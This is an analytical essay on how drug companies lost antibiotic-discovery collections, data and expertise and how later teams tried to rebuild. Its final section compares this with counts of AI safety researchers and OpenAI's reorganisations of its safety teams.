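Boundy-Mills and colleagues write that many microbe collections are "quietly destroyed, dispersed or lost". The losses they document were at universities and government laboratories. Cornell University began a reference collection in the 1920s that grew to thousands of bacteria that cause plant diseases. It moved to two campuses in California, and when the second closed the department in 1994, the collection went to a government laboratory in Maryland. Staff there later found no trace of it except a handful of strains that someone had deposited in Peoria, although 259 strains with its catalogue numbers survive in another public collection. At Oregon State University, a broken cold room destroyed a professor's collection of viruses that infect food bacteria around 1995, a year before he retired and the university shut his laboratory.

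A collection can also decay while someone is still keeping it. When a yeast specialist at Syracuse University retired, his cultures went to California in glass tubes. Many were well over 20 years old, although such cultures normally last five to ten years. More than half were still alive, which surprised the recipients, but the rest had died. Freeze-dried samples like many of Pfizer's can last much longer. Scientists have revived freeze-dried spores of the fungus *Neurospora* after nearly 65 years.

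Few losses from drug companies are on record, but that is only weak evidence that few occurred, because a company has good reason to publicise a gift to a university and none to announce that it has destroyed a collection. Some collections also passed out of public view without being destroyed. Wildman says that GlaxoSmithKline had sold its natural-product samples by 2003 but doesn't say who bought them. For a time, a vegetable-seed company owned the plant cells that Phytera had grown to find drugs. Boundy-Mills and colleagues say that large collections are especially hard to save because a former student or colleague can't take on an entire one. Even the public collection in Peoria had become too short of staff to accept many more collections.

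Drug companies destroyed microbes even while their antibiotic research was still running. In an earlier account of Merck's methods, Borris wrote that the company usually destroyed cultures that were inactive in all its tests. *Discovering new bioactive molecules from microbial sources* says that until the 1990s, companies generally kept only the strains that had shown some activity. This made sense when a strain's only use was to make a known chemical. Genome sequencing has since shown that a strain may have dozens of gene clusters, most of them inactive under ordinary laboratory conditions, so some of the discarded microbes could probably have made something useful. Companies may well have thrown away more strains this way than were lost when they closed their laboratories.

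The strains they kept have a different weakness, since companies have already searched them for decades. *High-Throughput Screening of Natural Product and Synthetic Molecule Libraries* warns that old libraries often yield known antibiotics again. Researchers can try to get new chemicals from the same strains by changing how they grow them, growing two species together or altering their genes. All of this takes skilled microbiologists, so an inherited collection is of little use to a group that only knows how to repeat the old tests.

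### What the databases leave out

The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American non-profit, opened the SPARK database in September 2018 to save results from abandoned antibiotic projects. It concentrates on Gram-negative bacteria. That October, six months before going bankrupt, Achaogen agreed to contribute the results of a discontinued project. *Novartis Provides Data to SPARK, Pew’s Platform for Antibiotic Discovery Research* records that Novartis followed with data from three projects it had stopped earlier in the year. All four projects targeted enzymes that help build the bacteria's outer membrane. Merck and the Japanese company Kyorin also contributed data.

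In November 2021 Pew handed SPARK to a group at the University of Queensland that tests chemicals for academic researchers for free. By then SPARK covered nearly 160,000 compounds and had more than 800 users in over 60 countries, according to Blaskovich of Queensland and Hyun of Pew. But it had only a little over 120,000 data points, fewer than one per compound. A chemist deciding whether to revive a compound would want to know how well it kills several species of bacteria, how toxic it is to human cells and how the body breaks it down. Queensland planned to add toxicity results and data on Gram-positive bacteria.

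AntibioticDB, the other main database, has fewer compounds but more detail on each. It launched in 2017 to help scientists revisit abandoned drugs, and the Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership, a non-profit in Geneva, has led it since 2021. Reviving an abandoned drug has worked before with daptomycin, which earlier developers had discarded and Cubist later sold as Cubicin. In October 2025 AntibioticDB had 3,513 entries, more than four times as many as in 2018, largely because its curators had searched old journals and an encyclopaedia for forgotten natural products. Between April 2018 and October 2021 about 4,000 people used it a total of 17,690 times, or roughly 400 times a month. Neither these figures nor SPARK's show whether anyone found a better drug candidate as a result.

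AntibioticDB lacks much of what a medicinal chemist would want to know. It normally has no separate entries for close variants of a compound, because companies rarely published full results for each one. A chemist trying to improve an old lead may therefore spend months remaking variants that already failed. The database also does not focus on compounds that harm human cells as readily as bacteria, because Galarion and colleagues reason that chemists can seldom fix this fault. That is sensible for a list of possible drugs, but someone who rediscovers such a compound may find no warning. About a third of the entries lack a searchable chemical structure.

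Both databases depend on what companies publish or donate, which is very little for natural products. Borris writes that he could not have reviewed the industry's screening because so little information had appeared about its methods, hit rates and failures. Charles Knirsch described Pfizer's failed Gram-negative compounds without naming any of them, so a curator could not use his account.

The reasons for stopping a project are even harder to recover. AntibioticDB lists a drug's status as "unknown" if it went through human trials but was not approved, and the curators could not establish why. The reason a project stopped determines whether its compound is worth another look. A drug that a company dropped because of poor sales forecasts may be a good candidate for a non-profit developer, while one that damaged animals' kidneys probably isn't. Shlaes described why Wyeth's penem project failed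 about 25 years after the fact, but no one has done this for most projects.

Lynn Silver, an antibiotic consultant who helped to update SPARK, said that the field had already lost "countless years of experience" in the industry's exodus, and that the database could at least save some of the researchers' results. It could save more if companies asked departing staff to write a few pages on each project, covering what they had tried, what went wrong and who decided to stop. Such notes would miss some of the tacit knowledge, but staff could record why they abandoned each compound, which outsiders can seldom work out from the compound itself.

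## Attempts to rebuild, and whether lost skill or hard science held them back

The shortage of new antibiotics is weak evidence of lost skill on its own, because drug companies ran some of their largest searches while their antibacterial units were still fully staffed, and most of those searches failed. Even if a company saved every strain and documented every failure, a later team might still find no new antibiotics because the science is too hard. Better evidence comes from teams that survived a closure, a company that left and came back, and the projects that small firms now propose.

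### Searches that failed with experts in charge

Researchers published the first complete bacterial genome in 1995. In *Drugs for bad bugs* (2007), David Payne and his colleagues at GSK described how they searched such genomes for drug targets. Over seven years they evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 high-throughput screening campaigns. In each campaign, robots tested a large library of compounds, usually against a single bacterial enzyme.

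GSK sensibly looked for genes that many bacteria share, that bacteria cannot live without and that have no human counterpart, so that a drug against them would kill many species and spare the patient. Karen Shaw, then a vice-president at Cubist, described the results at a workshop summarised in the National Research Council's *Challenges in Screening* (2014). The 70 campaigns produced 16 hits, which led to five leads. GSK's chemists optimised two, and neither reached human trials.

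GSK found five leads in 70 campaigns, which is the success rate of about 7% that Ciabuschi and Lindahl cite. Vallance, who ran GSK's research at the time, reported that Pfizer found four leads in 62 campaigns (Vallance, 2014). Together the two companies found nine leads in 132 campaigns. At the industry average he quoted, 80% across all fields of medicine, they would have found about 106. The Pfizer figures come from a personal communication rather than a publication, but its success rate was close to GSK's.

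Tommasi, Brown and colleagues (2015), in *ESKAPEing the labyrinth of antibacterial discovery*, reviewed the 65 screening campaigns AstraZeneca ran between 2001 and 2010 and named getting drugs into bacteria as a major scientific challenge. Süssmuth, Kulike‐Koczula and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance*, reached a similar conclusion about GSK and AstraZeneca. Both companies could find molecules that bound tightly to a target, but had much more trouble finding ones that killed whole bacteria. *High-Throughput Screening of Natural Product and Synthetic Molecule Libraries* adds Cubist, Wyeth, Bristol Myers Squibb and Bayer to the companies that spent heavily on such screens with very little success.

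Skill may still have mattered in these failures, because the companies were using their experts on an unfamiliar method. Lynn Silver, the consultant who helped to update the SPARK database, points out that scientists discovered almost all classes of antibiotic empirically, by finding a substance that killed bacteria and later working out how it did so (Silver (2023), in *Challenges in Novel Antibacterial Drug Discovery*). The genomic screens reversed that order. GSK's team had also been somewhat disrupted. Payne and his colleagues write that several companies, including GSK, "moved back" into antibacterials after 1995, so the campaigns were partly an attempt to rebuild.

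GARDP, the non-profit that runs AntibioticDB, has since tried the older method of starting with tests on live bacteria, this time with modern chemistry. *48,015 → 0* (Bradford, 2024) describes how its scientists tested 48,015 compounds from three Japanese drug companies on highly resistant strains of *Acinetobacter baumannii* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, two of the hardest Gram-negative bacteria to kill. They had chosen 38,415 of the compounds because their shape and charge suggested that they would get into such bacteria and stay there. The screen confirmed two hits, and neither was good enough to become a lead.

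| Search | Method | Hits | Leads | Reached human trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSK, 1995–2001 | 70 campaigns, mainly against enzymes | 16 | 5 | None |
| Pfizer | 62 campaigns, against enzymes and whole bacteria | Not given | 4 | Not given |
| GARDP, reported in 2024 | 48,015 compounds, against whole bacteria | 2 | None | None |

A run of failures this long is compatible with a small chance of success. If none of 70 campaigns produced a drug for human trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%, because at that rate a company would have roughly a 5% chance of 70 failures in a row. At 4%, it would need about 17 campaigns for an even chance of one drug, and at 1% it would need about 69. GARDP has continued on this basis, and by April 2024 it had tested 192,000 compounds and almost 4,000 natural extracts. Of its 70 projects, 22 were still active.

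Bradford also reports an internal CARB-X estimate that the world needs about 6,000 basic research projects a decade to get six high-impact treatments. CARB-X funds such projects, so it benefits if people believe that many are needed. Even so, screening has produced very few approved drugs. A 2023 review that Bradford cites found only one antibiotic approved since 2000 that came from a screen, the tuberculosis drug bedaquiline. Its discoverers tested compounds on whole bacteria and identified the target afterwards.

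### Getting a drug into the cell and keeping it there

In most of the failed screens, the outer membrane and pumps of Gram-negative bacteria were an obstacle. The outer membrane has a watery layer of sugars and fats that repels oily molecules, so a drug usually has to enter through porins, narrow protein channels that favour small, water-loving molecules. But water-loving molecules have difficulty crossing the inner membrane, which is an oily double layer. *Small-Molecule Antibiotic Drug Development* explains that a drug with a target inside the cell therefore needs two nearly opposite properties.

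A simple model shows how the membrane and the pumps reinforce each other. Suppose a drug crosses the membrane in either direction at a rate p, and the pumps remove it at a rate e. The amount inside stops changing when entry equals exit, so that

p × C(outside) = (p + e) × C(inside)

and the concentration inside is p/(p + e) of the concentration outside. If the pumps work nine times as fast as the drug leaks across, only 10% of the outside concentration reaches the target. A membrane that lets in half as much lowers this to about 5%. The patient would then need 20 times the dose that the test-tube result suggested, which may be a toxic amount.

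Antibiotics that work on Gram-negative bacteria weigh 414 daltons on average, compared with 813 daltons for drugs that work only on Gram-positive bacteria, which lack the outer membrane. Their ratio of water solubility to oil solubility is also about 400 times as high, going by the averages in Süssmuth and colleagues' review. Fluoroquinolones, the family that includes ciprofloxacin, meet the conflicting requirements of the two membranes by changing their charge. As Shaw explained, they pass through the porins in a charged, water-soluble form and then lose the charge, which lets them cross the inner membrane and evade pumps.

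Company libraries contained few molecules like these. Chemists had built the libraries largely around Lipinski's rules, which are guidelines for oral drugs, and most antibiotics break those rules. Shaw blamed this for much of the failure, and said newer libraries were no better because companies had designed them for other diseases. An antibacterial chemist could have warned against this, and some probably did. The shortage of leads therefore came from poorly chosen libraries as well as difficult biology. Even a company with good antibacterial chemists would have struggled with a library designed for heart disease.

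Choosing a single enzyme as the target also made resistance more likely. Bacteria acquire mutations about once in every million to once in every billion cell divisions, according to *Antibiotic Discovery and Resistance*. If one bacterium in 100 million has a mutation that protects the target, and an infection contains a billion bacteria, about ten of them would survive the drug and multiply. If the drug also hit a second, unrelated target, a bacterium would need both mutations at once to survive, and the expected number of survivors would fall to about one in every ten million patients. Many of the most successful antibiotics hit more than one target, but the genomic screens looked for drugs that hit exactly one.

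Newcomers have since worked out part of the entry problem. Chemists at the University of Illinois measured how more than 180 compounds build up inside *Escherichia coli* and published the "eNTRy rules" in 2017. The rules recommend a rigid, fairly flat molecule with an amine, a nitrogen group that carries a positive charge. Chemists have used them to turn a drug that worked only on *Staphylococcus aureus* into fabimycin, which also works on Gram-negative species. A university group thus succeeded at a task that large companies had failed at, which is consistent with the research on scientists who die in mid-career. The rules still have limits. GARDP used them to select most of the compounds in its unsuccessful screen.

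The Pew Charitable Trusts attributed three decades of failure mainly to gaps in basic science, especially about Gram-negative cells. *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery* (Lewis, 2013) gives the same reason for the failure of synthetic compounds, but attributes the end of natural-product screening to the growing difficulty of finding new chemicals among the known ones. More skilled staff would have helped with screening by recognising known chemicals sooner, but they could not have increased the number of new ones in the soil.

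### Teams that stayed together and a company that returned

AstraZeneca's screening record was poor, but the team behind it went on to produce drugs. In 2015 the company moved its antibacterial unit in Massachusetts into a new firm, Entasis, and gave it $40 million. Ruben Tommasi and Alita Miller, who had written up AstraZeneca's failures with three other scientists and knew them in detail, were still working together at Entasis in May 2016 (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2016).

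In May 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Entasis's sulbactam–durlobactam for pneumonia caused by *Acinetobacter*. Sulbactam is an old drug that many strains can destroy with enzymes, and durlobactam blocks those enzymes. The drug company Innoviva had bought Entasis in 2022. A second drug, zoliflodacin, began at AstraZeneca and passed to Entasis, which developed it with GARDP. In December 2025 AMR.Solutions welcomed the approval of two new agents for gonorrhoea, including zoliflodacin.

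The other was gepotidacin, from GSK. GSK had kept its antibacterial unit, and David Payne was still there in 2016, according to Pew's list. Gonorrhoea is a Gram-negative infection, so both of the companies with well-documented screening failures eventually produced a new kind of drug against a Gram-negative species. Both drugs act on bacterial enzymes that fluoroquinolones also attack, not on the untried targets from the genomic era. They bind to those enzymes differently, which Süssmuth and colleagues consider valuable because bacteria that resist the older drugs are less likely to resist the new one.

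These cases give the most support to the view that skill matters, but they come from a selected group. Achaogen also had an experienced team and an approved drug, but it went bankrupt. AstraZeneca's scientists had discovered zoliflodacin before the spin-off, so a different company might have developed it from the reports and samples. Entasis shows more clearly how much it costs to keep a team together. AstraZeneca's $40 million was about 3% of the $1.2 billion that Gargate and colleagues estimate for a complete antibiotic programme, although Entasis needed much more money before it had a product.

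Roche provides a different test because it gave up its antibacterial research and later started again. In 2000 it spun off the unit as Basilea, a Swiss company that took over several of its compounds. Basilea won US approval for one of them, ceftobiprole, in 2024. It also designed BAL30072 to enter Gram-negative bacteria by binding to iron, a nutrient the cell actively imports, but liver damage ended that project after Phase I. Basilea's experience did not protect it from toxicity, which chemists often cannot predict.

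Roche returned to antibiotics partly by buying other companies' work. In 2013 it licensed murepavadin, a synthetic antibiotic that the Swiss firm Polyphor had modelled on a natural defence molecule, but later gave it back. Roche also tested about 45,000 macrocyclic peptides, ring-shaped molecules unlike those in an ordinary drug library, against whole bacteria. One of them killed *Acinetobacter*. Roche's chemists spent years improving it, partly because an early version clumped with fatty particles in the blood of rats. They developed it into zosurabalpin, which blocks the machinery that carries building material to the bacterium's outer membrane. Roche scientists described the drug in *Nature* in January 2024, and by 2025 the company was preparing a Phase III trial.

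Roche's success suggests that a large company can rebuild antibacterial research more than a decade after leaving, but it is a single case. Roche also had advantages, including chemists and toxicologists from its other research, money for a long project and a nearby spin-off full of former colleagues. Roche and GARDP each screened between 45,000 and 50,000 compounds against whole bacteria, and Roche got a drug while GARDP got nothing. With odds this low, the difference could easily be luck. Roche's unusual library, which contained molecules that others had not already searched, is at least as likely an explanation as the skill of its staff.

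The response to a weak hit also differed. Shaw distinguished between looking for a hit, which means starting with an easily killed microbe and sorting through many results, and looking for a drug, which means starting with the most resistant microbe. GARDP chose the second approach to avoid paying for years of chemistry on compounds that would never get into the cell. That choice is reasonable for a non-profit, but a company with its own chemists can afford to keep a compound that needs a lot of improvement.

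In 2018 Sanofi took a third way out, transferring its infectious-disease research unit near Lyon, about 100 people, to Evotec, a German company that does research for other firms. Sanofi also paid Evotec €60 million up front. Like the Entasis deal, this initially kept colleagues together. But Evotec works on whatever its clients want, so a transferred chemist could end up working on another disease without changing employer. The arrangement protects the team from being disbanded better than it protects its members from being moved to other work, and the unit's initial size is a poor guide to how many people still do antibacterial work.

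### What reviewers found in new projects

The most direct evidence of missing skill comes from rejected grant applications. *Challenges and shortcomings of antibacterial discovery projects* (Theuretzbacher, Baraldi and colleagues, 2023) examined 91 rejected applications, drawn from 747 that two large funders had received between 2016 and 2020. The sample excluded duplicates, later-stage projects, anything other than antibiotics, and applications with too little information to assess. Only three of the 91 came from universities, and most of the rest came from small and medium-sized companies. Reviewers had made 463 critical comments on them, or about five per application.

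The most common complaint was that applicants had not tested their compounds properly or that the compounds were too weak. Many had tried too few bacterial strains to tell whether a drug would work on the ones that infect patients. About a third of the applications lacked enough data to assess the project or support its claims. Some proposed chemical families with a history of toxicity but planned no suitable safety tests. Others had already seen bacteria quickly become resistant to their compounds but had no plan to deal with it. An experienced microbiologist or toxicologist would probably have caught these mistakes within a day, since the tests for resistance are simple and the old toxicity problems are on record.

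Theuretzbacher and colleagues also asked six veterans of antibiotic discovery which skills were missing. The first author drafted a list from the literature and her own experience as a grant reviewer, and asked the experts to comment and add to it. They could not agree on a ranking, but there was reasonable agreement on two critical gaps: setting criteria for when to continue or stop work on a compound, and designing early studies to show that it works in an animal.

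Some of the faults have other causes besides inexperience. The table sorts the main ones by what would be needed to correct them.

| Fault in a project | Would experienced staff correct it? |
|---|---|
| Tests on too few bacterial strains | Mostly, since the methods are standard |
| No rule for when to stop | Yes |
| No plan for resistance | Partly, since laboratory tests predict resistance imperfectly |
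| Weak or missing animal studies | Partly, since small firms often lack money or access to facilities |
| Too little of a natural product to test | Partly, since producing more is expensive |
| Poor entry into Gram-negative cells | Only to a limited extent, since nobody has a general solution |
| Unexpected toxicity in people | Only to a limited extent, since cell tests predict it very poorly |

Some of these gaps are likely simply because the firms are small. About half the small and medium-sized firms in the field have fewer than ten employees, so many cannot employ a specialist for each stage, even if suitable people are looking for work. In the earlier example of five specialisms, a firm of eight could employ one expert in each, but it would lose a whole specialism whenever one of them left. Large companies avoided this by sharing toxicologists and pharmacologists among many projects.

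The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the problem the company closures caused. Reviewers always find faults in applications they turn down, and old proposals from inside Pfizer or Novartis, or rejected applications for cancer research, might have had similar weaknesses. Selecting only unsuccessful applications also makes the field look worse than it is, since small firms originated more than 80% of the antibiotics now in clinical development. A fairer test would compare applications from teams with and without former company scientists, using reviewers who did not know which were which.

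The panel's emphasis on stopping rules nonetheless suggests how skill could matter even when the science is hard. Suppose a doomed project costs $5 million if a good team stops it after one year, and $15 million if a less experienced team continues for three. A funder with $150 million could then support 30 projects with the first kind of team but only ten with the second. If one project in a hundred succeeds whoever runs it, the first funder has about a 26% chance of at least one success and the second about 10%. The experts in this example are no better at finding drugs, but they more than double the chance of getting one because they waste less money. (The costs are invented, and successful projects would cost more than either figure.)

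Former company scientists would also remember which ideas had already failed. Jennifer Leeds has complained that young researchers repeat work from 25 years ago. Reviewers saw a similar problem, as many applications resembled existing drugs or old projects without explaining what was different. This repetition results fairly clearly from lost people and unpublished records, and it slows the search without making the remaining problems harder.

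### Hiring advisers instead of colleagues

CARB-X and GARDP offer advice along with their other support because expertise has "not been automatically transferred" to small firms and universities, as Theuretzbacher and colleagues put it. Advisers who once ran projects at large companies can tell a young firm which test to do next, or whether to stop. Each adviser can help many firms, so this is a sensible way to use a scarce skill. Theuretzbacher and colleagues want governments or charities to pay for a central service that would combine these advisers with laboratory testing and training.

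Many parts of such a service already exist. AMR.Solutions lists recorded lessons from CARB-X's training camps, an encyclopedia and webinars from GARDP, and a European scheme called INCATE that gives start-ups advice and up to €250,000. A Canadian network ran 12 lectures on the whole path from discovery to marketing between January and April 2026, for 100 to 500 Canadian dollars. Those lectures totaled about 18 hours, which is too little time to learn when to use a stopping rule, though enough to learn what one is.

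Collins's laser builders needed contact with someone who had already succeeded. A mentor who looks at a firm's data every month provides some of that contact, while a webinar provides very little. Neither can replace a medicinal chemist who makes new variants every week. Entasis had such chemists from the start, and Wyeth's penem project depended on ten of them. Advice therefore seems more useful for decisions a team makes a few times a year than for skills it needs every day.

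The supply of mentors is shrinking. In the notice for a September 2026 webinar, GARDP warned that more and more expert researchers were leaving or retiring, and that the ability to develop new antibiotics was at risk. GARDP's concern was the number of researchers, but for mentoring their age matters more, because most people who ran a discovery project in the 1990s must now be at least in their late fifties. Funders can still hire many of them as part-time advisers, but this will become harder over the next ten years.

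### What machine learning can replace

Researchers already use machine learning for some of the searching. Süssmuth and colleagues describe how researchers trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules, 120 of which stopped *E. coli* from growing, and then applied it to about 6,100 existing drugs and drug candidates. The model picked out 99, and 51 of them worked in the laboratory. One was halicin, announced in 2020, which cleared *Acinetobacter* from wounds in mice. The 52% success rate is about ten times the 5% rate in the training set, although the two sets contained different kinds of molecule.

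A similar search for drugs against *Acinetobacter* had more modest results. Researchers trained a model on about 7,500 molecules and then used it to search 6,680. Of the 240 that met their criteria, nine were active, or about 4%. The best, abaucin, kills *Acinetobacter* but few other species. A third group trained models on 39,312 compounds and searched more than 12 million for activity against *Staphylococcus aureus*. It found a promising compound that also worked in mice.

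Newer models design molecules instead of choosing from a list. In August 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported using computers to generate and rank more than 36 million possible compounds. Chemists made 24 of them, and seven killed or stopped their target bacteria. In mice, one reduced gonorrhoea infections and another reduced skin infections with drug-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*. Seven out of 24 is an impressive result for new molecules, especially compared with GARDP's two hits in 48,015. However, the GARDP screen used much more difficult bacteria.

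These models speed up finding hits, which was already one of the easier steps. When GSK screened about 1.7 million of its compounds against *Shigella*, a Gram-negative cause of dysentery, 2,269 compounds in seven classes passed tests that included strains from patients. Yet *The repurposing of Tebipenem pivoxil as alternative therapy for severe gastrointestinal infections*, which reports the screen, proposes an existing antibiotic as the treatment. Similarly, Bradford points out that halicin killed many kinds of bacteria in the laboratory but lacked the other properties of a drug.

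After a model selects a molecule, chemists must still find a way to make it, and microbiologists must test it on strains from patients and check for resistance. Pharmacologists then find out whether enough of it reaches an infected lung. *Antibiotic Resistance Crisis* treats machine learning as a first filter before laboratory tests, and notes that many candidates fail in living animals. The MIT team needed specialists at all these stages, and neither of its compounds was ready for patients when the team published.

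Machine learning could eventually help with the harder steps too, such as predicting which molecules get into Gram-negative cells or damage the kidneys. It can be good at this kind of problem when it has enough examples, but antibiotic research has too few. The eNTRy rules rest on fewer than 200 compounds, and companies published little about the thousands of variants that failed. Silver wanted to save those results for chemists, and they would be just as useful for training a model. Losing them could therefore hold back machine learning for the same reason that it holds back a new team.

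Machine learning probably reduces the need for screening specialists and some medicinal chemists. But it supplies several thousand plausible molecules, which increases the value of people who can decide which ones deserve an expensive animal study. The expert panel described that judgement as one of the skills that are often missing. AI systems are improving fast enough that they may acquire it, but none of these projects tested whether they have.

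### How much of the shortage lost skill explains

Companies were running out of new kinds of antibiotic before most of them closed their research units. A review of 217 antibiotics derived from natural products, which AMR.Solutions summarised in December 2025, shows that most of the original natural products reached patients in the late 1940s and the 1950s. Introductions of improved versions peaked in the 1980s. Lost skill therefore cannot have caused the initial shortage, though it may have made the later shortage worse.

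Comparing the size of the two effects also suggests that hard science mattered more than lost skill. Experienced teams at GSK and Pfizer found leads about one-twelfth as often as the industry average for all diseases. Even if lost skill has since halved the success rate of antibiotic projects, which would be a large effect, the difficulty of the problem and the companies' unsuitable libraries and targets would together matter about six times as much. This comparison applies only to finding leads for new kinds of antibiotic. Improving an existing class is much easier because chemists know how changes to an established antibiotic affect its activity, while a lead for a new target comes with no such knowledge. Pompliano, who had helped write GSK's account and was by then at Merck, drew this contrast in *Antibacterial discovery* (2007).

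Skill probably matters more for the easier work of modifying existing classes, because there is more existing knowledge to use. Sulbactam–durlobactam is one example, and Venter (2019) notes in *Reversing resistance to counter antimicrobial resistance* that almost all antibiotics approved in the previous 30 years were modifications of earlier classes. If teams that know those classes break up, the supply of improved drugs could fall even if the science gets no harder. This makes the loss of expertise more serious for patients over the next 10 or 20 years than the record on new classes suggests.

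Lost skill probably explains a minor part of the shortage of new antibiotic classes, perhaps a fifth or less, and a larger part of the weakness of early projects at small firms. The estimate of a fifth is a judgement based on the halving example and the dates, and better data could change it a lot. Comparing how often projects with and without former company scientists produce leads, for the same species and type of chemistry, would make the estimate much more precise. The 141 groups with drug candidates in the latest count in *Multi-year analysis of the global preclinical antibacterial pipeline* would be a good place to start, because funders already support many of them and could check their staff lists and results.

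## Where alignment research capacity sits and what has happened to safety teams

About 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, according to the most detailed public count, though the true number could be twice as high. Most of them worked outside the large AI companies. But those companies own the most capable models and the computers needed to study them, so their decisions affect much more research than their own staff carry out. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has broken up or reorganised its safety teams several times since 2024.

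### Counts of alignment researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) listed 67 active technical AI safety organisations and estimated that they had 604 full-time-equivalent researchers. Technical AI safety is somewhat broader than alignment research because it includes work such as protecting models against misuse. McAleese estimated that another 500 people worked in policy, governance and advocacy.

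McAleese's list is detailed enough to sort the organisations roughly by sector, though he does not do this himself. A few small groups are hard to classify.

| Where they work | Researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | 90 | 15% |
| Smaller companies | 73 | 12% |
| Universities | 136 | 23% |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% |
| Non-profits and independent researchers | 254 | 42% |

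The largest employer is the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50 people, followed by Anthropic with 40. The figure for non-profits includes 20 people at MATS, a fellowship programme that trains newcomers, so not everyone counted does research full time.

McAleese estimated these numbers by looking at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, and then making what he calls an intuitive guess. For the large companies he relied partly on research agendas and papers, which miss people who seldom publish or who spend only part of their time on safety. One reader replied that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, where McAleese had 30. Another noticed that his figures for past years keep rising because he keeps finding older groups he had not known about. This reader calculated that if that pattern continues, the current total is 50% to 100% too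 low, which would put the real number between about 900 and 1,200. In another copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese told a reader he had never come across the organisations the reader listed.

The field's growth is harder to estimate than its size. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was 300, so the number seems to have doubled in three years, but some of the increase comes from a more thorough search. His fitted growth rate of 21% a year understates growth because it assumes that every organisation has always had its present number of staff. It counts Google DeepMind's 30 researchers from 2010, for example, which inflates the early numbers. The field has clearly grown, unlike antibiotic discovery at large companies.

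In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) estimated a much higher number of safety staff at the companies. A summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts her rough estimate at about 373 people across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 15.

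Hiring between the two counts can't plausibly explain a thirteenfold difference. According to the summary, Olson's figure comes with no definition of "safety". The word can cover people who remove abusive content, write usage policies or try to trick a model into misbehaving before its release. McAleese tried to count only people who work full time on technical safety research. OpenAI might have 15 alignment researchers or a few dozen, but probably not 200.

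How exposed the field is to one company's decisions depends on which count is more accurate. By McAleese's figures, the field would lose about 2.5% of its people if OpenAI dismissed all its alignment researchers. If Olson's count of 373 replaced McAleese's figures for the same companies, the large developers' share of the field would rise from 15% to 42%, and OpenAI alone would have 22%.

Some specialisms make up only a small part of the total. McAleese counts 122 researchers at organisations he classes under interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He counts 11 under AI control, which tries to limit the harm a model could do even if it were working against its developers. He counts eight, in three organisations, under agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. The agent foundations count would have been 18, but the Machine Intelligence Research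 Institute, founded in 2000, ended its technical research in 2024, and he now lists it as an advocacy group. That decision, which involved no company, removed more than half of the specialism's listed researchers.

The totals by specialism are even rougher than the rest, because McAleese gives each organisation only one label. All 40 of Anthropic's researchers count as interpretability specialists, for example, and anyone who works on control at the AI Security Institute counts under testing. Still, with only eight people, a couple of retirements would matter.

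### The break-up of OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. It told Bloomberg News that it was integrating the members more closely into its other research, according to IBNS's *OpenAI dissolves team overseeing security of future AI models* (2024). Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable human work), also resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI distributed his AGI Readiness team among other departments.

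The best estimate of how many safety staff OpenAI lost comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a critic of the company who worked there as a governance researcher until April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained that August. OpenAI did not dispute his number but said it was proud of its safety record. McAleese's figure of 15 for the following year is similar, though both estimates come from people outside the company.

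He also said that people did not coordinate their departures, describing them as "people sort of individually giving up". By the earlier arithmetic of teams and skills, a field that loses people this way keeps its skills but loses nearly all its working groups.

OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in July 2026. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left after two years in the post, and the company placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

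A month later the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, first repeated the report and then added OpenAI's denial. The company said that the team still existed and that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, and apparently nobody lost a job. They disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

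By the definitions used for drug companies, none of these events was clearly abandonment or absorption. In the Novartis case, which was abandonment, the company closed its antibacterial programme and nearly everyone left the field, whereas OpenAI kept many of the people and most of the research subjects. Absorption requires that researchers end up supporting the company's products, but Kokotajlo said that some former Superalignment members had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. Others may have changed subject, but an organisation chart can't show which ones did.

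Merging safety and research teams has a reasonable case behind it. The people who train a model make most of the decisions that determine how it behaves, and a safety researcher working beside them may find problems sooner than one in a separate department. The risk is that a leader responsible for both has to choose between them whenever a safety study would delay a release. Constantin raises a different problem, that no single team now has the whole picture. A model that is good at both hacking and biology might be more dangerous than a specialist in either field would expect.

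Nearly all these reports concern OpenAI, which journalists have followed more closely than its competitors, so they do not show whether safety teams elsewhere were more stable.

### Where the leavers went

Goldman names ten safety researchers who left OpenAI between May and August 2024, including Sutskever, Leike and John Schulman, another co-founder. Fortune (2024) had reported the earlier departures of Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner. OpenAI reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information. Later reports give the next employers of only some of these people.

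| Researcher | Position at OpenAI | Next employer |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-leader of Superalignment | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Co-founder | Anthropic, then Mira Murati's new company |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-leader of Superalignment | Safe Superintelligence, which he started |
| Andrea Vallone | Founder of the Model Policy research team | Anthropic, on its alignment team |

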